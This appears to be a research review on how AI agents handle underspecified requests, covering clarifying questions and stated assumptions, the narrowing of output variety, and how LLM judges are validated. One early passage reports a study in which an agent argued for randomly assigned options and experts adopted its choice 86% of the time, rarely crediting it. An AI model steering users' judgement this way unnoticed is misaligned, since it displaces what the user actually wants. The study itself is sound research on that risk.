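According to Darwin AI, 32% of the times people interrupted Claude, they did so to supply missing technical context. In some of these cases the agent probably should have asked, but in others it may have had no reason to suspect the missing facts.

Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026, mainly to see whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. The study is therefore more relevant to how well users specify tasks than to when the agent should ask for clarification.

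An experiment from October 2026 raises a different concern about offering people a choice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The analysis included four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists didn't know about the coin flips.

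Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The specialists may have found the arguments convincing, and both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But the result weakens the usual reason for asking, which is to find out what the user wants. If an agent presents two options and argues for one, the reply may mostly reflect the agent's preference. An agent that needs the user's judgement could describe both options evenly and withhold its recommendation until the user has answered.

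## Research agents that answer on an assumption

A research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Like a workflow agent, it can take many steps based on a misreading of the request. The mistake can be harder to notice than wrong totals in a payroll file, because a report on the wrong question can still be accurate and well sourced. The user may have to read most of it to see the problem.

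*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse such reports become when the request leaves something out. Its test, Underspec-DR, appeared in October that year.

### What three researchers left out

To find out what people omit, Wen and colleagues asked three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, to spend two weeks using an agent called DR Tulu on questions from their own work. The participants rewrote each query and submitted it as a new request until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of the resulting 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query contained information that the first one lacked.

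Two authors sorted the additions into three kinds. Of the 176 first queries, 45% lacked some information about scope, which limits the question to a time, place, population or field. 37% lacked precise technical terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as what it should compare or how it should look. The shares overlap because 21% of the queries lacked more than one kind of information.

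Participants shared only conversations in which the first answer had failed, so the percentages exclude vague queries that got a good answer straight away.

### Shorter versions of the same question

The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from the queries in three existing benchmarks. They cut the mention of the COVID-19 pandemic from a question about home delivery of HIV drugs during the pandemic. In a question about stroke risk, they changed "non-aspirin NSAIDs" to "pain relievers". From a request for plugins for Obsidian, a note-taking program, they cut the part asking for a detailed comparison of the plugins' strengths and weaknesses. They also made a version of each query with all these kinds of information removed.

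GPT-5.4 mini did the rewriting. Two authors checked the results, revising 6% to make them sound more natural and 8% to hide the technical terms properly. In a separate test on the participants' own queries, GPT-4o correctly distinguished rewritten queries from the ones people had typed only 58% and 54% of the time in two attempts.

Three agents answered the queries: DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR, which are fairly small models trained for research, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covered what the complete query had asked for. In the table, "ns" marks scores that did not differ significantly from those for the complete query.

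| Benchmark and agent | Complete query | No preferences | No scope | Generic terms | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA, DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.694 (ns) | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| ResearchQA, Tongyi-DR | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| ScholarQA-Bench, DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.504 (ns) | 0.431 (ns) | 0.438 | 0.308 |
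| ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 | 0.524 | 0.495 (ns) | 0.489 (ns) | 0.496 (ns) | 0.377 |
| ScholarQA-Bench, Tongyi-DR | 0.438 | 0.414 (ns) | 0.357 | 0.395 (ns) | 0.207 |
| DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.441 | 0.407 | 0.358 | 0.258 |
| DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.387 (ns) | 0.359 | 0.325 | 0.214 |
| DeepResearch Bench, Tongyi-DR | 0.431 | 0.423 | 0.390 | 0.350 | 0.259 |

Removing the scope significantly lowered coverage in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, as did replacing technical terms. Removing preferences significantly lowered it in four, mostly by smaller amounts. Removing everything lowered coverage in all nine, by 26% to 65%. That last version leaves out more than most real queries do, since only about a fifth of the participants' first attempts lacked more than one kind of information.

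The small effect of preferences is less certain than the table suggests. Only 150 of the benchmark queries stated any preferences, compared with 477 that had a scope to remove and 409 with terms to replace, so a real difference is harder to detect. The scoring may also be insensitive to preferences, because a judge checking for the right facts would not penalize four pages of prose that contained them, even if the user wanted a table.

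Agents with stronger research skills lost more points when the query was incomplete, and Wen and colleagues also conclude from this that such agents depend more on a complete query. But an agent that starts at 0.840 has more points to lose than one that starts at 0.610. As a share of their original score, all three agents lost between 60% and 65% on ResearchQA, and on ScholarQA-Bench the agent with the best score on complete queries lost the least.

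Citation quality hardly changed. With everything removed, the share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was significant. Tongyi-DR doesn't cite its sources in a form the researchers could check. A user who judges a report by its references therefore couldn't tell that it answers a different question.

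### Few agents noticed

Wen and colleagues sorted the runs by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went on, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. The third outcome was the most common for every agent. Even with everything removed, 74% to 93% of runs on ResearchQA and 48% to 80% on DeepResearch Bench showed no awareness that anything was missing.

Agents that noticed a query was underspecified usually stated an assumption. GPT-5.4 was a partial exception, since on the vaguest ResearchQA queries it asked for clarification in 18.1% of runs and stated an assumption in 7.6%. Nobody was there to answer its questions, and a response that only asks a question covers none of the points on the judge's list. If the averages count the runs where it asked as zero, those runs account for roughly 0.11 of the 0.395 drop in GPT-5.4's score, although asking may have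 been the right thing to do.

These three agents may not be typical. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often left them unstated. If a travel plan assumes a car without saying so, a traveller who relies on public transport could book a hotel before finding out.

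### Worse answers after a stated assumption

In three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more coverage than runs in which the agent was unaware. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's guideline, which favours stated assumptions in many cases.

This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. As Wen and colleagues point out, agents may notice an omission mainly when it is serious, and guess correctly when it is mild. Suppose half of the shortened queries are mild cases that lose 0.1 of coverage and half are serious cases that lose 0.4. An agent states an assumption in 5% of the mild cases and 25% of the serious ones, and the statement has no effect on the rest of the report. Runs with a stated assumption would then lose 0.35 on average, and the other runs 0.23. Even if stating the assumption reduced the loss in serious cases to 0.35, runs with a stated assumption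 would still lose more on average (0.31) than the others.

The score also leaves out the user's chance to correct the assumption, because the test ends before the user can reply. One query was about how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches worms. Given a rewritten query with only "a fungus" in place of the name, DR Tulu announced that it would cover two kinds of system, one of them unrelated to worm-trapping, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user who read that announcement could have replied with the name of the species.

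*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a programming tool that lets developers correct a model's assumptions. The model lists the choices it made that the request didn't specify. For a login system, the list might include storing passwords with MD5, which is outdated. The developer changes that entry to a safer method, and the tool rewrites only the code that depends on it. Wu found an average of 3.8 such assumptions per task across 180 tasks. The best open-source setup scored only 0.66 out of 1 when its assumptions were compared with a reference list, so developers would have no chance to correct the ones it missed.

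### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test would randomize whether an agent states its assumption. The agent could choose an interpretation and write one report. Half of the users would receive it with the assumption stated at the top, and half without. The reports would otherwise be identical, so any later difference in quality would come from what users did with the statement. A third group would answer a clarifying question before the agent started. Researchers would score the reports after one round of corrections and record how much time each user spent.

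The users would have to be people with a real need, because the result depends on whether they notice a wrong assumption. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, showed why we can't assume they will. They gave 180 people an assistant's answers to everyday problems, such as choosing a smart lock and getting it installed within a week. Two of every three answers broke a stated requirement, for instance by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions.

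Users who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer instead of 81. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers they received matched the preferences they had just given. But they accepted faulty answers more often when a question had covered the part of the decision containing the fault (60%) than when none had (43%). A question can improve an answer and also make the user less likely to check it. A stated assumption might reassure users in the same way, or it might show them what to check.

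The closest existing comparison tests only clarifying questions. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models research 100 topics twice, once alone and once with up to five chances to question a simulated user. Being able to ask brought the reports closer to a target report by an average of 6.39 points out of 100, improving 74.4% of them and making 19.9% worse.

Early questions helped most. Llama 4 Maverick gained 8.8 points from one round of questions at the planning stage, nearly as much as the 9.7 points it gained from asking at every stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.1 points from asking at the planning stage and 4.7 from asking at every stage. When two people replaced the simulated user on ten tasks, the gain was 5.5 points, compared with 7.2 with the simulated user. The study did not test agents that stated an assumption and let the user correct it.

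### Scoring against one hidden intention

The main limit of Underspec-DR lies in how it defines a loss. Write S(answer; query) for how well an answer covers a query. The effect of an omission is the average of

S(answer to short query; full query) − S(answer to full query; full query)

Both terms use the full query, which the agent never saw in the shortened condition. A good answer to the question the agent received can therefore count as a failure.

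One full query was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the query left out the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. That report may have been better for a doctor who wanted an overview of the inhaled drug. The lower score reflects a real loss for a user who meant tonsillectomy, and the participants' conversations suggest that such users are common, but it is a poor measure of how well the agent worked.

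Sometimes removing detail from a question made no difference to the score or even raised it. The answer to a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema scored a perfect 1.0 whether or not the question gave the severity. In a question about purifying biogas, the rewrite replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The broader answer still covered the original materials.

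Scoring each answer against the short query as well would help to show why an answer scored low. If the tonsillectomy answer scored 0.42 on the full query and 0.85 on the short one, the agent did good research on what it was asked. If it scored badly on both, the research got worse.

The search records are some evidence of worse research. With everything removed, agents jumped between subtopics more and refined their searches less. They found more new documents but made no more use of what they found in later searches. More of their search terms came from neither the query nor anything they had read, which suggests they relied on associations from training. However, a broader question calls for a broader search, so these changes don't prove the agents searched badly.

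Other tests are designed the same way. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked 20,160 agent runs against the full task, including requirements the agent had never been told. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their target report is only "one reasonable outcome for the query".

*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) instead proposes adding context to questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" The evaluator receives invented follow-up questions and answers that describe the person asking, and judges the response for that person. Repeating this with different invented users would show which of them an answer serves. If the scores were weighted by how common each kind of user is, the broad report on tranexamic acid could score well overall while still failing the surgeon.

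### Should users specify everything?

Wen and colleagues advise users to state the scope and use precise terms, but users can't always do so. A junior researcher may only learn the name of a technique from the first answer, and so can't use it until the second query.

Much of what users could add is also unnecessary. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather where it matters. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out.

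Relying on a model's defaults is risky when the model changes. After an update, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when not asked to. This matters most to a developer whose instructions run thousands of times, since someone who asks once can look at the answer.

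Models miss more requirements when a prompt lists many of them. They met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%, so about three or four went unmet. Some requirements conflicted, but models also dropped ones with no obvious conflict, such as using analogies. When Yang and colleagues used an automatic search to choose which requirements to state, the prompts became 41% to 45% shorter and the results improved by 3.8%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists.

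Removing information can occasionally help. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on programming problems after deleting one constraint from each. The share of correct programs still fell on average, by 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, whose descriptions are short, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, whose problems come with examples, input formats and value ranges.

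Deleting a constraint made only a small net difference on LiveCodeBench because it fixed an average of 29 programs per model and broke 39. In one problem, the program had to find the shortest trip through every city on a road network. The right method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path, which gives 2 × 9 − 7 = 11 in the sample. One model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 2 × 9 − 4 = 14. After the researchers deleted a line limiting the length of each road, it used the right method. They think the line had led the model to use a memorised solution that didn't suit the problem.

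Akli and colleagues count 47 problems on which vaguer wording or a deleted constraint improved the results of at least two models and worsened none. They take this as a sign that the original text was misleading, but coincidence could explain much of it. If each model's improvements had fallen on problems at random, about 58 problems would have improved in two or more models after vaguer wording and about 31 after a deletion. The actual numbers were 69 and 27, including problems on which some other model did worse.

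The difference between the two benchmarks is better supported. A research query is usually a sentence or two, so HumanEval is the closer comparison. On HumanEval, deleting a constraint broke about five programs for every one it fixed.

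## Open-ended requests and the loss of variety

A request for a metaphor about time has thousands of acceptable answers, so a system doesn't need to ask a clarifying question before it writes one. It can still serve its users badly if it gives nearly all of them the same metaphor. Each user gets an acceptable reply, and only someone who compares many replies can see the repetition.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a large scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the Allen School (2026), the lead author's department at the University of Washington.

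### Fifty answers from each model

The researchers first built Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to ChatGPT. They took English messages of 15 to 200 characters from WildChat, then used GPT-4o to find the open-ended ones and sort them into categories, such as brainstorming. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's category labels 74.7% of the time.

They then drew 50 answers per query from each of 25 models and measured how alike the answers were. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

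similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Answers to different queries typically scored 0.1 to 0.2.

When the researchers compared pairs of a single model's answers to the same query, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Users therefore can't expect many new ideas from switching to another chatbot.

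### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated answers are the wrong comparison, because two answers to the same query share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length even when their ideas differ. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

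In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of pairs of answers had a similarity score above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the repetition is real but smaller than it appears when compared with unrelated answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, a method that does not use vectors. Of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of 2,150 answers from models in the original study. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters, rivers and weavers, but weavers turned out to be rare. Having one dominant idea instead of two does not make the answers more varied. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so other requests probably produce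 somewhat more varied answers. The newer models' answers still had an average similarity of 0.805 across all twelve topics.

Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them. A human baseline would help settle whether AI is narrowing culture, but it matters less to a user who wants ten ideas for a slogan and gets ten versions of the same idea.

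Kirsten and colleagues counted answers instead of measuring similarity. They gave ten models requests such as one for a short story about a well-known chemist. Ten attempts at the same request produced an average of 1.9 to 4 different valid names, depending on the model. Together, the models named only 2% to 24% of the people on the matching Wikipedia lists. Many of those people are obscure, so there is good reason to leave them out when the request is for someone "well-known". But every model named more people when asked for several at once, so the models could produce more names than they usually did.

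### How training narrows the answers

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web. The result, called a base model, gives fairly varied answers. Developers then train it on examples of good replies and on human preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preferences reduce variety because raters favour typical text. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. The paper expresses this as

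reward = true quality + α × ln P_base(answer)

where P_base is the base model's probability for the answer, which stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the raters' bias. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and tested whether the more typical answer got a higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Some of this may not be bias, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical.

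Preference training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among answers of equal true quality, the best solution is

P_new ∝ P_base^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6, and the probabilities become about 84%, 15%, 1.3% and 0.02%. A mild preference for the typical joke nearly eliminates two of the four. These values are illustrative. The measured α doesn't give γ for any real model, because β varies and the researchers estimated α from the average probability per token rather than the probability of the whole answer.

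Errors in scoring can narrow the output in the same way. Developers often train a reward model to predict human ratings, and Jiang and colleagues found that these models matched people's ratings less well when the answers were about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good jokes 0.2 higher, training with a β of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of that joke's probability to the other's by e² ≈ 7.4.

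Preferences are only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at successive stages in training Tulu 3, an open model. Variety, scored as 100% minus the average similarity, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example replies and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the drop came before preference training began, although some of the base model's variety may have come from bad poems.

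### How often each answer should appear

For open-ended requests, calibration applies to the outputs themselves instead of to stated confidence. It means that the frequency of each output matches a suitable target distribution:

P_model(y) = P_target(y) for every output y

Suppose a user asks a model to pick a number from 1 to 10 to decide a raffle. Each number should have a 10% chance, but the model picks 7 in 73% of attempts and each of the others in 3%. Every answer is valid, yet 7 comes up about seven times as often as it should, and each other number less than a third as often as it should.

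The entropy of these answers is about 1.18 nats, and e^1.18 ≈ 3.2, so they are about as varied as an even choice among three numbers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides 3.2 by the number of valid answers, which gives a diversity of 0.32 out of 1.

Developers can increase variety by raising the temperature T, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 1. With only the ten numbers to choose from, a temperature of 2 would cut the share of 7 from 73% to 35%. But a model also gives tiny probabilities to thousands of useless tokens. If 10,000 of these each have a probability of one in ten million, they make up 0.1% of the output at temperature 1 and about 57% at temperature 2.

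For the raffle, a developer can block everything except the ten numbers, but nobody has such a list for a story. Across 14 models, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found good and bad tokens mixed far down the ranking, so any cut-off that removes the bad ones also removes good ones. The losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cut-off discards a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten points, the model can still produce only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the good texts. The problem persists in newer models. The same paper reports that GPT-5.5, asked to name a random city in the world, repeatedly chose Valparaíso in Chile.

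Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* describes a prompt that tells a model to write a random string and use it to make its choice. For the raffle, the model could add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the total by 10 and add 1 to the remainder. With reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, the method came close to true random sampling. An ordinary random number generator would still be simpler and easier to check for a raffle.

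### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which changes only the prompt. The user's request, such as one for a short story about a bear, stays the same. A standing instruction directs the model to write five possible responses to each query, sampled at random from the full distribution, and to give each a numerical probability. In another version, the instruction is to write only unlikely responses, with probabilities below 0.10.

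The reasoning is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. The most typical response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most typical response to a request for five jokes with their probabilities is a varied list. Software can then draw one joke from the list at random, or the user can choose one.

In one test, the model had to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye". Three attempts with ordinary prompting all began with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed behind his turntables.

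The method raised measured diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, and may not help with lists of facts. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers to simple questions. It covered 89.8% of the answer space when simply asked for many answers, but 84.3% when it also had to give probabilities. With a small Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 88.6% to 89.8%.

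The basic version of Verbalized Sampling lowered the quality of the writing, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though less so for larger models. Asking for five answers without probabilities also lowered quality. Two variants avoided the loss and improved quality in larger models. In one, the model reasons step by step first, and in the other it produces answers in batches over several turns. On questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as naming a US state, nearly all the answers remained correct.

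Variety also helped in training other models. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each, then trained smaller models on them. Training on questions written one at a time lowered the smaller models' average score from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on questions from the multi-turn variant raised it to 37.5%.

Rewording the request helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling images. The most effective ones cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the study didn't measure quality.

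### Training on a whole distribution

Spectrum Tuning changes the model itself. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Each training example describes a task and then lists many outputs in random order, such as one person's survey answers, poems in a particular form or draws from a normal distribution. The model learns to predict the outputs y_1, y_2 and so on, but not the description:

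loss = −Σ_k ln P(y_k | description, y_1, …, y_{k−1})

Over many examples, this loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose 70% of the balls in an urn are red and 30% are blue. A model that predicts 70% red has an average loss of 0.61 nats per ball. Predicting 90% red raises the loss to 0.76, and predicting 50% raises it to 0.69. The model therefore gains nothing by giving the most common output a higher probability than its frequency. Because each prediction also depends on the earlier outputs, the model learns to adjust when the examples differ from its initial predictions.

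The researchers tuned three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and compared the tuned models with the base and chat versions. On 22 tasks with many checkable answers, they counted the different valid outputs in 100 attempts. On seven other datasets, mostly of human answers, they measured the distance from a target distribution using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The table shows averages over the three models.

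| Version | Different valid outputs, description only | Different valid outputs, description and three examples | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Chat | 11.7 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 | 0.069 |

Without examples, the base models mostly produced invalid outputs, while the chat models produced valid but repetitive ones. When given examples, an untuned base model did nearly as well as a tuned one, so the model could already produce much of the variety before chat training.

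Spectrum Tuning lowers output quality. Given only a description, the tuned models produced valid outputs more than 60% of the time, compared with more than 70% for the chat models. They also did worse than the chat models on general tests of ability and often ignored exact instructions such as "in five words". On one set of 100 chat prompts, many with such requirements, the tuned model was no better than the base model. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for giving the best single reply and for producing a well-matched distribution, because the two goals may be too hard to combine. Others have kept reinforcement learning but added rewards for rare or varied outputs, according to the survey of earlier work in *PRISM* (2026).

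### Who sets the target

Each of these methods assumes a target distribution. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat all valid answers as equally desirable. Verbalized Sampling aims for the base model's distribution. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the 50 US states were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. That would be a poor target for a geography quiz, which would then ask about California far more often than Vermont. Spectrum Tuning matches whatever data the developer collected.

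When a request is a matter of taste, the model should usually aim for the user's own taste, which it can learn from examples such as a list of favourite novels. Chat training seems to make models worse at adapting to examples in this way. Sorensen and colleagues compared chat and base versions of models 76 times on tasks that required adapting to new examples. The chat versions were significantly less accurate in 35 comparisons and more accurate in only 7.

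Questions of value are harder because the same system answers people who disagree. Sorensen and others have proposed several forms of pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect diverse values. In one form, distributional pluralism, the model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population, while in another, Overton pluralism, each reply presents the range of reasonable views.

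Suppose 60% of adults in a country favour compulsory voting and 40% oppose it. A model that matched this distribution would argue for compulsory voting to six users in ten and against it to the other four. Each user would see only one side and wouldn't know that others had seen the opposite. A reply that presents both sides is better for someone trying to form an opinion, and it can also mention the 60–40 split. But a researcher simulating a survey of 1,000 adults needs 600 answers in favour and 400 against, rather than 1,000 balanced essays.

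Matching a population's opinions also requires someone to choose the population. A view with 60% support in one country may have 30% worldwide. On factual questions, a model shouldn't try to match opinion at all. If a fifth of the public believes a false claim, the model shouldn't assert it one time in five. Presenting several views also requires someone to decide which ones are reasonable, but readers can see which views the reply includes and object to the selection.

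### The case for the same answer

Many users and developers need the same request to give the same result. A developer who runs a program every night may compare its output with the previous night's to see whether anything has broken. Scientists need colleagues to be able to repeat their analyses. Two employees who ask an assistant about the company's holiday policy should learn the same thing, even if the wording differs.

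The argument is strongest for decisions about people. Suppose two customers return the same faulty kettle, and the shop's rules allow either a refund or a repair. An assistant that chooses at random may give one customer a refund and the other a three-week repair. Each decision is acceptable alone, but treating the two customers differently is unfair. Checking whether each output is in the acceptable set can't reveal this problem, because it considers one output at a time. For the same reason, it can't reveal a lack of variety, such as a thousand acceptable metaphors that are all about rivers.

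Random choice is sometimes the fair option. If ten equally qualified pupils apply for one school place, a draw with equal chances treats them alike. The school would need a random generator that parents can check, because a language model that picks 7 too often would not give each pupil an equal chance.

Consistency can also harm people other than the user. If a town has twenty good plumbers and an assistant recommends the same one to everybody, every customer is satisfied but nineteen plumbers lose business. Varying the recommendation would be fairer to the plumbers and serve the customers just as well.

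Kirsten and colleagues call variety and consistency complementary. For most requests, one can identify which parts of the output should vary and which should stay consistent.

| Request | What should vary | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A joke about coffee | The joke, between users and between attempts | The subject |
| Twenty ideas for a product name | The ideas within the list | The requirements for the name |
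| A number for a raffle | The number, with equal chances | The procedure |
| A view on compulsory voting | The views within each reply | The range of views that each user sees |
| A refund for a faulty kettle | At most the wording | The decision for customers in the same position |
| A nightly data conversion | Nothing | The output for the same input |

A developer can sometimes provide both consistency and variety. For example, software could make a random choice once for each writing project and save it, so that an author who reopens a file finds the same story but another author gets a different one. By default, models often provide neither. The wording changes between attempts, which is enough to break a program that compares text, but the idea stays the same, even when the user wants a new one.

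## Automated judges when more than one rating is defensible

Developers often have one language model, called a judge, grade the output of another, because human raters are slow and expensive. If the judge accepts only one rating where several are defensible, it will penalise outputs that should pass. A model trained on its scores will learn to avoid those outputs.

Developers usually test a judge by having several people rate the same items, treating the majority's choice as the right answer (the "gold label") and counting how often the judge agrees. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this procedure can lead developers to pick the wrong judge when an item has more than one reasonable rating, a condition the paper calls rating indeterminacy. For example, whether a comment is toxic can depend on the culture it comes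 from, and whether a long answer is helpful depends on how much the reader wanted to know.

### Two ways of collecting ratings

In a forced choice, the rater picks one option, while in a response set, the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. A response set resembles the robot planner's prediction set, but it records what a person considers defensible and has no guarantee.

The instructions given to a rater are themselves a request, and they can be underspecified too. Write O for the options on offer and Q for the response sets that a rater could give. The rating task is underspecified if

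|O| < |Q|

that is, if there are more possible response sets than options. A yes-or-no question has two options but three response sets: yes, no, and both. A rater who thinks both answers are reasonable has no way to say so in a forced choice. If the developer adds "maybe" and tells raters to choose it whenever yes and no are both reasonable, there are three options and three response sets, and the task is fully specified.

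### From response sets to scores

Suppose people rate a chatbot's reply as acceptable or unacceptable. Let a be the share of raters who would mark only "acceptable", u the share who would mark only "unacceptable" and b the share who would mark both. When forced to choose, a fraction f of those who would mark both pick "acceptable". The forced choices are then

- acceptable: a + f × b
- unacceptable: u + (1 − f) × b

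while the shares of raters who mark each option in their response sets are

- acceptable: a + b
- unacceptable: u + b

The last two can add up to more than 100%, because some raters count in both. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the same paper under its original March 2025 title, uses matrices for these steps so that they work for any number of options. It also includes a step before them to account for rater error, since a hurried rater may mark something different from what they would mark after careful thought.

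Suppose every rater finds both options defensible, and 60% pick "acceptable" when forced to choose one. A judge that always answers "unacceptable" agrees with 40% of the individual ratings, although no rater rules out that answer. It scores 0% against the majority's choice, while a judge that always answers "acceptable" scores 100%. With response sets, which record every option a rater finds defensible, the two judges score the same because each omits one option that every rater would accept.

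The same 60–40 split could also come from two camps, with 60% of raters accepting only "acceptable" and 40% accepting only "unacceptable". A judge that outputs "unacceptable" would then contradict most raters. Forced choices look identical in both situations. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices determine the response sets only when the task is fully specified. With two options, this is because the shares a, u and b add up to 100%, so two of them are free to vary, but the forced-choice split gives only one number.

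To compare judges by response sets, the researchers run the judge several times, work out how often it marks each option and take the squared difference from the human share:

error = Σ (judge's share − people's share)², summed over the options

They average this over all the items. A lower error is better.

### How two judges can change places

In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, people and two automated judges rate the same reply. The judges' percentages are shares of their repeated attempts to rate it.

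| | Only acceptable | Only unacceptable | Both | Forced choice if both seem right | Forced choices (acceptable, unacceptable) | Marked in response sets (acceptable, unacceptable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | Unacceptable | 40%, 60% | 50%, 60% |
| Judge A | 0% | 60% | 40% | Acceptable | 40%, 60% | 40%, 100% |
| Judge B | 40% | 50% | 10% | Acceptable | 50%, 50% | 50%, 60% |

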